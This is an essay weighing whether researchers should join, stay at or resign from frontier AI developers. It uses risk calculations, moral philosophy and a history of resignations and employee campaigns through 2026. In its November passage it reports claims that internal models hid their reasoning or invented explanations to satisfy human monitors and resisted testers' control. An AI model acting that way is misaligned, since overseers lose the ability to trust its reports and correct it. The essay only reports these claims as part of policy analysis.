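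Suppose a year of extra safety work removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay removes one percentage point, which is worthwhile even on the generous assumption. If the risk is 1 per cent, the delay removes 0.1 percentage points, which is worthwhile only on the more modest assumption. This calculation includes only people alive today. Delay looks better if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

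Such calculations don't settle whether it is acceptable to impose a risk on people without their consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would probably save her. Most people also see a moral difference between creating a danger and failing to remove one that already exists, although consequentialists generally don't. But no AI policy, including waiting, could win the agreement of all eight billion people. People can reasonably demand that someone accountable to them make the decision, with honest information about the risk. A researcher who stays therefore has a reason to support laws that give the public a say, even if her employer opposes them.

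The researcher may still argue that her joining exposes nobody to more risk than they would face anyway. This is a good answer to someone who complains that she has made his life more dangerous, but not to someone who complains that she is one of the people putting him in danger without his permission. On Kutz's view, the second complaint is enough to make her accountable to him.

### The charge of self-indulgence

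A researcher who refuses a job that someone more reckless will then take may seem to put her own moral purity above other people's safety. Jonathan Glover, in the same article as his example of the bean-stealing bandits, described this as a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. Williams answered the charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay in his book *Moral Luck* (1981).

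He argues that the charge of self-indulgence is about motive. A person who helps is self-indulgent if he is thinking mainly of his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it, rather than helping because somebody needs it. Refusing to do what would produce the best outcome doesn't show that a person has this motive. A man who dies courageously doing what he takes to be his duty may be foolish, but nobody would call him self-indulgent, partly because he has sacrificed so much.

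Someone who refuses to take part may say that even if others bring about an evil, it will not be through her. Williams points out that she could say this for different reasons. She may be afraid of being contaminated, too proud to let other people's threats dictate what she does, or horrified by the work. Only some of these motives are suspect. He doesn't think integrity is itself a motive. People show integrity by acting on what they care about most, which is usually something other than their own integrity.

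Utilitarians can be self-indulgent as well. Williams imagines a man who abandons someone who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare, but who cares less about the people he is helping than about seeing himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A researcher who stays at a frontier developer is open to the same suspicion if she likes to think of herself as the responsible person doing unpleasant work that purer people avoid.

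Williams's answer rebuts the charge that a person who refuses has a bad motive, but it doesn't show that refusing is right. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, given that twenty lives were at stake. An AI researcher who believes her presence makes extinction less likely has far more lives to consider than Jim.

The researcher is also far less certain than Jim or George. Williams limited his argument to choices where refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to something worse, and he accepted that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be. Jim can see the soldiers and their guns, and George has it on good authority who will get the job and how that man will behave. The researcher is guessing who would replace her, whether she would be more careful than that person, and whether her company makes the world safer. If she turns the job down because she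 doesn't trust those guesses, she is thinking about what might happen to other people, so the charge of self-indulgence doesn't apply.

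## What resigning, speaking out and organising have achieved

A researcher who objects to her company's work can leave, or she can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad while lorries were taking away their customers. He concluded that the customers most likely to complain had left, and that managers could ignore the lost income because the government made it up.

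Resigning works when the loss hurts an organisation and its managers know why people are leaving. If an engineer quits quietly and the company soon replaces her, neither condition holds. Speaking out works when managers need the person complaining and believe she might otherwise leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

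Hirschman treated organisations whose output affects everybody as a special case. A customer can escape a bad toothpaste by switching brands, but a researcher who leaves a frontier developer still has to live with what it builds. That gives her a reason to keep pressing the company from outside, and also a reason to stay. Hirschman was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in the government to prevent something worse. The worse the policy became, the more indispensable they felt and the harder they found it to leave. The argument for staying to shape the technology can trap a safety researcher in the same way, because the more dangerous she thinks it is, the more valuable her presence seems.

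### Departures from 2023 to 2026

Most of the view counts in this table come from Lichtenberg, whose colleagues at Fortune used generative AI to help research the comparison. The counts cover different lengths of time, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Who left | Company and date | Reach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Press coverage worldwide | A joint statement by experts on extinction, four weeks later |
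| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Little until the press reported OpenAI's exit terms in May | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million views | OpenAI disbanded his team and set up a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours | No visible change of policy |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 115 million views | Reactions from senators of both parties, and Amodei's first pacing essay after four days |

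Hinton left Google at 75 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He was not trying to punish Google, which he said had acted responsibly. He gave his warning only five months after ChatGPT launched, when people mostly reacted to AI with astonishment and, as Lichtenberg points out, there was no public backlash for him to draw on.

Leike resigned from OpenAI in protest in May 2024, within hours of Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The two had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. A few days after resigning, Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he was doing similar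 research at Anthropic. OpenAI addressed part of his complaint by setting up a safety committee, but Altman was one of its members and the Superalignment team no longer existed.

Kokotajlo, who researched governance at OpenAI, raised his concerns inside the company before he resigned. In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to a Chinese summary of the interviews, Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders were very good at hearing everyone out, saying they agreed and then doing nothing.

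When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company required departing staff to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. He refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, and within a week OpenAI had released most former staff from the promise. By then it had also told former staff that it would not take their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

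This is the clearest case of a departure changing what a company did. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press report exposed a rule that OpenAI could not defend and could repeal while giving up almost nothing. The company faced no other pressure to repeal it that week. The repeal also made later protests easier, because former staff could speak without risking their savings.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to lift non-disclosure agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously (Stars and Stripes, 2024). In their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they explained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were still legal. California partly closed this gap in September 2025 with a law protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks. Many other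 people had asked for such a law by then, so the letter's share of the credit is harder to judge than Kokotajlo's.

Sharma had led safeguards research at Anthropic. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and described pressure to set aside what matters most. He left to write and study poetry. His letter warned that "the world is in peril" but made no specific demand that Anthropic could meet. Fifteen days later, the company's new policy dropped the pledge to pause. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the week of Sharma's letter over a different danger, the use of advertising in ChatGPT and its potential to manipulate people.

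After leaving OpenAI, where he led policy research until 2024, Miles Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, because he does not think they should audit themselves. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after working on the safety reports for a dozen launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, where one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. He thought OpenAI's habit of releasing a model and then repairing its faults could not cope with failures on that scale, and that he and his colleagues were too busy with the next launch to consider a fundamental change.

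### Coxon's argument

Coxon was 27 and had worked on AI for three years, mostly at OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned that September. In the New York Magazine interviews he said that the work had at first felt similar to other mathematical research, and that he had been content to leave strategy to others. That changed when he saw what Anthropic expected of its coming models. He feared that the next one, or the one after it, would have research ideas as good as a person's and could work largely unsupervised.

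Coxon made up his mind after discussing the following year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. As he remembers it, some people in the conversation no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation. He had assumed that the whole of society would be dealing with superintelligence by the time it was close.

He wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He told the American broadcaster NPR that nobody yet knows how to control such systems safely, or whether researchers will find out in time if the companies keep racing.

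Coxon then asked why people who believe this keep building, and Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his answer. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. Those at Anthropic had, but they felt they had to build advanced AI first because they trusted nobody else. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). Even if Anthropic's staff were right about their rivals, he did not think they had the authority to take the risk for everyone.

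Coxon had two replies to the claim that the race is happening anyway. He wrote that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This puts the burden of proof on those who accept the race, who would have to show that a slowdown could not work. He also thought that a slowdown was becoming more likely. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) quotes him as "optimistic about the potential for coordination", since warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable.

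The demand for extraordinary confidence is reasonable when the possible loss is permanent and the person taking the risk has imposed it on others. But a defender of Anthropic could make a similar demand of anyone who wants one careful company to stop while others continue. Coxon's optimism is the better reply, because he proposes that the companies slow down together. His optimism covers American companies, and he said much less about how to include China, beyond telling Axios' *Scoop* that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about both China and OpenAI.

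Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not explained what people were supposed to do. Coxon largely agreed. He later described his plan as not wanting to take part, resigning, more or less telling everyone, and then having no idea what to do next. The criticism is fair if his warning is judged as a plan of action, but a person can have good reason to stop doing dangerous work before working out what the world should do.

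Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, because employees own none until they have stayed six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his forecast is right. He did not claim to have caught Anthropic doing anything wrong, and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead. He expected that it would, reasoning that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

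### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

The Irish Times quotes a message in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Several colleagues then supported him under their own names. Besides Hubinger and Marks, they included the safety researcher Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

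Their support probably strengthened Coxon's warning as much as his resignation did. A company can dismiss one former employee as bitter or misinformed, particularly one who stayed four months, but that is much harder when the head of a safety team who still works there says he is right. Hubinger's estimate, though, would have attracted far less attention if Coxon had not just resigned.

Those who stayed gave different reasons. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is "trying its best", though he admits it is not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Others took the opportunity to urge senior executives to pause development, the Irish Times reports. Pamela Mishkin, who once led economic research at OpenAI, encouraged people who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

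In the New York Magazine interviews, Coxon suggested that people stay partly to cope with powerlessness, because they feel safer when they can watch the next model being trained. Kokotajlo described a *moral debt* among people at these companies, who repeatedly told him that they would first gain power and credibility and then use them to do good. But they gain power by building the technology they fear, and they can postpone doing good as long as a competitor is still developing it.

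Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI before joining and later leaving Anthropic, thought both companies had concluded that they should keep building, but for opposite reasons. In his view, OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and the wickedness of its competitors. The eight people interviewed had all left, so their accounts lean towards disappointment. Somebody who stayed and won an argument inside would tell a different story, but confidentiality might prevent her from telling it in public.

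### What employees have done together

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international project to create technical and policy tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. A copy of the list of signatories shows 1,134 people on the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures soon afterwards.

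They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, explains that this let people sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous, while David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future without a negotiated slowdown soon. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned.

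Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Endorsing it required little of them, because it called for government action and placed no obligations on companies. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The LinkedIn numbers include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

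Still, a public list of names can create *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without it, people who share a worry may each keep quiet because they believe they are almost alone. Even if they all know that their colleagues are worried, they may not know that their colleagues know it too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing. Once people in China, America and the various companies could see that the rest also wanted to slow down, he wrote, "that's when coordination becomes possible". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Hinton, Altman and Amodei signed in May 2023, had the same purpose.

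Groups are also harder to replace and to punish. In the earlier illustration, if employers can't find replacements, 1,000 departures delay AI by 88 days instead of 26. And a company that could easily dismiss one critic can't dismiss half the people who run its training.

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed that a collective threat to resign can reverse a company's decision, though their cause had little to do with caution about AI. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and the board gave way within two days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the employees also had a valuable share sale to protect. A threat to stop building AI would be harder to organise because the employees who carried it out would lose money.

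Google's employees used the same kind of pressure for a moral cause in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from American military drones, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. The protest changed one company's behaviour for several years but didn't stop the project, which is broadly consistent with the inevitability argument. A campaign to slow AI therefore has to reach several companies at once.

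Researchers at frontier developers have more power than most employees because the best are scarce. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that staff helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company based its policy on what it saw in its own technology, and Curi adds that executives had begun to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

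This power has limits. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. When staff objected to the company's work for the Pentagon, Altman told them that they might have views on particular military strikes but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder.

Mishkin and others have tried to make employees' pressure more lasting through the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, announced in the week Coxon resigned. It aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". A standing organisation can keep track of a promise long after an open letter has stopped getting news coverage. The coalition's effectiveness will be easier to judge once a company has broken a commitment and the members have had to respond.

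In late November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about models that the companies had not released. Axios reported the warnings after speaking to more than two dozen sources, most of whom it did not name. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises their claims that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or invented explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had at times been unable to control them. Some employees wanted all new training to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, several feared that executives had lost touch with the danger and would put profit first.

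OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that a model is not safe merely because a company keeps it internal. Anonymity protects people who still have access to the evidence. Coxon lost that access when he left. But outsiders can't question anonymous sources or judge how much they know. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Congress could call them to testify.

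### An example of conditional pledges

Suppose ten researchers run a company's training. Nine would refuse to begin the next training run without better safeguards, but only if enough of the others refused too. Two of them need one other person to refuse, two need two, one needs three, two need five, one needs six and one needs eight. The tenth would never refuse. Nobody will go first, so the run begins on time, although each of the nine would have refused if the other eight had.

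Now one of the two most willing researchers, who each needed one companion, resigns in public over the missing safeguards, and her colleagues count her as the first to refuse. The other of the two joins her, and two refusals are enough for the two people who needed two companions. With four refusing, the person who needed three joins, then the two who needed five, and then the last two. One resignation has raised the number of refusals from zero to nine, though nobody has changed their opinion about AI.

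The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such chains in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) and showed that a small change in one person can stop them. If the second researcher needs two others to act first instead of one, nobody follows the first resignation. An observer would conclude that the team didn't care, though its members hardly differ from those of the team in which nine refused.

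Conditional pledges let researchers refuse together, so that nobody has to go first. Each researcher privately tells a trusted lawyer how many others must join before she will refuse. The lawyer looks for the largest group in which every member's condition is met, and announces the refusal only if such a group exists. For example, if nine researchers each need no more than eight others, all nine can refuse together.

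| What happens | Original team | Second researcher needs two others |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits for somebody else | 0 refuse | 0 refuse |
| One researcher resigns in public | 9 refuse, counting her | 1 refuses |
| All ten make conditional pledges | 9 refuse | 9 refuse |

A quiet departure can make matters worse. If the same researcher leaves without explaining why, and her colleagues do not count her as refusing, only eight willing people remain. The one who needed eight others now has only seven and drops out, so the largest possible refusal falls from nine people to seven. This illustrates Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics.

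In practice, a company that learned of the pledges could offer more money to the people on whom the chain depended, or dismiss them. Some people who pledged would break their promise. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but the protection is much less certain for a protest about what a company makes, and the law generally excludes managers. Pledges to refuse will also lose their force if AI agents become able to run the training without the people who pledged.

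A public resignation can matter even if it has only a small chance of leading others to resign. Suppose a researcher's resignation has one chance in a thousand of leading 1,000 researchers to leave, which would delay AI by 26 days. The expected delay is then about 37 minutes, roughly the same as the delay from losing her own work. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected delay is about six hours. These chances are guesses, and a resignation that the public ignores could also discourage people who were waiting to see whether protest works.

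### Did Coxon's resignation change what the companies did?

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. Altman supported it the same day and said OpenAI would put off its sale of shares until 2027 for safety reasons. He had told staff at a meeting earlier that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

The timing is hard to attribute to chance. If Amodei had been equally likely to publish on any day in August or September, there was about a 7 per cent chance that the essay would appear in the four days after the post. But the same events may have prompted both men to write, so the timing doesn't show that the post led to the essay. Coxon said that the attack on Hugging Face had increased his fears, and Amodei gave it as one of his reasons.

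The companies had also been moving in this direction for months. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow down or pause (BizPac Review, *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*, 2026). Amodei signed the employees' statement in July. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The government had already made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay one of its own, Fortune reports. On 4 September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were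 moving too fast (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

Sharma's resignation in February came before the summer's incidents and led to no known policy change. The July incidents, which no prominent resignation accompanied, led both companies to suspend some tests and more than a thousand employees to sign a statement, but neither company promised to slow its models down. In September a resignation followed the incidents, and within a week two companies had made public commitments. This suggests that the incidents made executives willing to act and that the resignation determined when they did. The comparison is rough, because it rests on three episodes that also differed in other ways, including how capable the models were.

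Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. Dated drafts of Amodei's essay would show whether he had begun it before 8 September and whether the commitments changed afterwards. The date when Anthropic first approached outside evaluators about working inside the company would also help, since such a plan usually takes more than four days to prepare. If the drafts and the approaches date from August, Coxon at most affected the day of publication, but if the commitments first appear on 9 or 10 September, he deserves much more of the credit. Messages in which executives discussed the risk of losing more staff would be evidence that employee pressure in general had an effect. Congressional investigators could ask for all of these records.

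Comparing companies gives only limited evidence of whether Coxon's resignation influenced executives. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call for caution although Coxon had never worked there. Executives may have been responding to the incidents, or the resignation may have worried the whole industry.

The effect on politicians is easier to trace, because they named Coxon. Bernie Sanders cited his concerns when promising a bill to pause AI development, though Sanders had called for regulation before. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Lichtenberg suggests the public was ready to listen because it had already turned against the industry's data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before, 64 per cent of respondents disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity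 prices.

Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's audience was almost 20 times as large as Leike's, but this is no evidence that his argument was better. Attention won this way may also fade before a legislature passes anything.

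Coxon most likely brought forward by some weeks a change that the incidents had made probable, and made the danger a more urgent subject in Congress. Even a small share of the credit could outweigh the effect of withdrawing his labour. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that Anthropic would not have delayed its next training run by six weeks if he had stayed silent. His expected contribution is then about two days of delay at one company. If that slows the whole field by a tenth as much, the field loses about five hours, which is eight times the 38 minutes it loses when an average researcher leaves. But Coxon's post had an exceptionally large audience. Anyone thinking of following him should expect an audience closer to Sharma's, and will do better if, like Kokotajlo, they can name something specific that the company can change.

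## Weighing a particular job and knowing when to leave it

Few researchers who resign will have Coxon's audience, so for most of them the choice depends on the work itself. A job at a frontier developer can lower the chance of catastrophe in some ways and raise it in others, and whoever takes it gives up the other jobs she could have done. The value of taking it is

(risk she removes − risk she adds by speeding AI up) − (the same difference for her best alternative).

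Nobody can measure these quantities well, but rough numbers show which of them a decision depends on.

### What 38 minutes costs

On the assumptions used earlier, an average capabilities researcher who works for three years brings dangerous AI forward by about 38 minutes. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, as it would if the risk were 20 per cent and a year of extra safety work removed a tenth of it. Since 38 minutes is about 72 millionths of a year, her work adds roughly 1.4 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is about 11,500 expected deaths, or about ten for each day of the three years. For a researcher 100 times as productive, the figure is more than a million expected deaths.

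Developing advanced AI sooner could also save lives. If it would prevent a tenth of the 60 million deaths that occur each year, bringing it forward by 38 minutes would save about 430 people. The last column of the table subtracts these lives saved.

| Risk that a year's delay removes | Risk she adds | Expected deaths | Net of lives that earlier AI saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.07 in a million | 580 | 140 |
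| 0.5 points | 0.36 in a million | 2,900 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 1.4 in a million | 11,500 | 11,100 |
| 5 points | 3.6 in a million | 28,800 | 28,400 |

Some people think delay would do no good, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes one way this could happen. If algorithms advance slowly while the stock of computing power keeps growing, progress may be much faster when it resumes, leaving less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. Anyone who expects this would put a negative number in the first column, and capabilities research would then count as reducing the risk.

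With the 2-point figure, a capabilities researcher who hopes to make up for her work in other ways, such as encouraging caution among colleagues, has to reduce the risk by 1.4 in a million. That is only one part in 70,000 of a 10 per cent risk. But if all 5,000 capabilities researchers in the example managed it alongside their main work, they would together remove 0.7 percentage points, or 7 per cent of the whole risk.

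### Comparing jobs

The same method gives a rough value for other jobs. These numbers again cover three years. Apart from those carried over from earlier, they are invented.

Suppose 1,000 safety researchers together remove one percentage point of risk, an average of ten in a million each. With the same rates of slowdown and replacement as in capabilities research, one more researcher removes only 1.2 in a million. Some of her findings will also make models more useful. If she speeds AI up a quarter as much as a pretraining researcher does, she adds 0.36 in a million of risk. At an independent organisation, poorer access to models might make her two thirds as effective. But less of her work would go into products, so suppose she adds 0.1 in a million.

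A security specialist works on a team of 200 that protects a model's weights from theft. Suppose the chance of a serious theft is 5 per cent without the team, the team halves that chance, and a theft would raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the company could not replace 30 per cent of her contribution, she lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 in a million. A policy specialist outside the companies might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive in passing a law that delays dangerous AI by three months, and a 1 in 25,000 chance of mistakenly causing such a law to fail.

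| Job | Removes (per million) | Adds (per million) | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at a frontier developer | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Safety research at a frontier developer | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Safety research at an independent organisation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Security at a frontier developer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Policy work outside the companies | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A safety researcher can credit her company job with saving about 6,700 lives compared with doing nothing, but only about 1,100 compared with the independent job. If her work at the company sped AI up half as much as pretraining does, she should take the independent job. Policy work inside a company could do more good or more harm.

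The figures for safety research assume that it can succeed. Let *c* be the chance that the kind of research the companies do could ever make superintelligence safe. The company job is then worth 1.2*c* − 0.36, the independent one 0.8*c* − 0.1, and policy work still 0.3. On these numbers she should join the company if *c* is above 65 per cent, work independently if it is between 50 and 65, and go into policy if it is below 50. Other inputs would move these thresholds, but the more she doubts that the companies can solve alignment, the weaker her reason to work at one.

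Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly said in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that people's estimates of the risk largely explain the disagreement. In his account, those who think alignment research has no real hope see an indefinite pause as the only option, while those who expect humanity to get through, and want to improve its chances, are much keener on working at the companies. But if no amount of research could ever make superintelligence safe, a pause would prevent a catastrophe only if it led to a lasting ban.

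### Advice for and against joining

80,000 Hours summarises its recommendation on working at frontier AI companies as "it's complicated". It first published its review in June 2023 and rewrote much of it in August 2024. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a version for the Effective Altruism Forum, it explained that the events of the intervening year had made it more concerned about such jobs.

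The organisation advises people to avoid most roles at frontier developers, including research and engineering that make models more powerful. It also advises against sales, marketing, fundraising, recruitment and operations, because these mainly make the company more successful. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Among technical jobs, it thinks building larger models speeds up dangerous AI the most, and adapting finished models for customers speeds it up less. It recommends safety research, some governance work and information security. It expects that security work would be useful even at an irresponsible company, but that communications work would not.

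80,000 Hours now gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she would probably do more harm than that candidate. 80,000 Hours also warns that influencing a company's culture should not be a main reason for joining, and that companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for safety jobs.

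Some people plan to do capabilities research for a few years, learn the field and then move to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this plan but doesn't rule it out. With the figures above, two years of pretraining work add 0.96 in a million to the risk. If she could have started safety research at the company immediately, she also forgoes a reduction of 0.56 in a million. If the experience makes her later safety work 20 per cent more effective, that work reduces the risk by an extra 0.08 in a million a year, and she needs 19 years to make up for the two she spent on pretraining. If it doubles her effectiveness, she needs about four. The plan therefore makes sense only for someone who would learn a great deal and expects many years of useful work afterwards. That expectation is doubtful if AI may soon automate the research.

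The organisation discloses a connection to Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong instead advise people never to work at a frontier developer, even on safety. They argue that the company will use whatever safety work makes its models more useful, and that the rest helps excuse further scaling. They doubt that a junior employee could raise the alarm in an emergency, because senior staff see the most important evidence, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single unmistakable sign of danger. They add that anyone good enough for these companies to hire could do good research elsewhere.

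The last point is persuasive and should make applicants look harder at their alternatives. The argument about whistleblowing is strong for new recruits but weaker for experienced staff, since the employees who spoke to Axios in November knew about unreleased models. The claim that safety work merely excuses scaling is too general. A company where no one understood alignment research would struggle to use even the best methods that outsiders discovered.

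Defenders of joining exaggerate too. They sometimes suggest that one motivated person could raise the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. At that rate, 1,000 safety researchers would raise it by ten points. Few people who know the field would claim that its current researchers are achieving that much, so a newcomer needs a specific reason to think she would add even a hundredth of a point.

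Todd wants anyone who joins a company to have a concrete strategy and to know why they can carry it out only there. He would like every leading company to employ some worried people, but he thinks most people who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years.

### Work outside the companies

The independent job in the comparison could be at several kinds of organisation. The British government's AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models and advise officials. METR and Apollo Research evaluate models for dangerous abilities. Redwood Research helped pioneer *AI control*, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI work on policy. University researchers can publish freely and train others.

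Governments cannot match the companies' salaries, as 80,000 Hours points out, so they find it harder to recruit. A good applicant is therefore much harder to replace at an institute that would otherwise leave the post empty for a year than at a company with many applicants. Some people have already moved from companies to government. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. It also tells staff at frontier developers that their influence "may disappear soon".

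Researchers can also consider new employers such as Resolution, a non-profit that Geoffrey Irving started to pursue several neglected lines of safety research. Irving told Reed, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in June 2026, that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence were broadly similar and might work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. An independent group can add something by trying what the companies are neglecting. Carlsmith, by contrast, joined Anthropic despite his worry that it may already employ too many of the people who care about safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company.

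Outside jobs have drawbacks too. An evaluator depends on developers for access, a university has far less computing power, and a government can change its priorities after an election. Leaving a company may also be harder than expected, because institutes that value their independence may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a developer.

### Salary, shares and colleagues

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company's roughly 5,300 employees had options and other share awards worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price of $83. That averages about $44 million each, excluding the founders. The research platform Hill estimated that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and about 600 had more than $100 million, so a typical employee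 had much less than the average but still enough never to need another job. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, those shares would have brought them about $1.9 billion.

The prospect of this wealth affected people before they had it. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that very few employees had left Anthropic, and that the prospect of a listing had definitely kept people there because they knew what leaving would cost them (reported in TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner*, 2026). Coxon was an exception, and left before he owned any shares.

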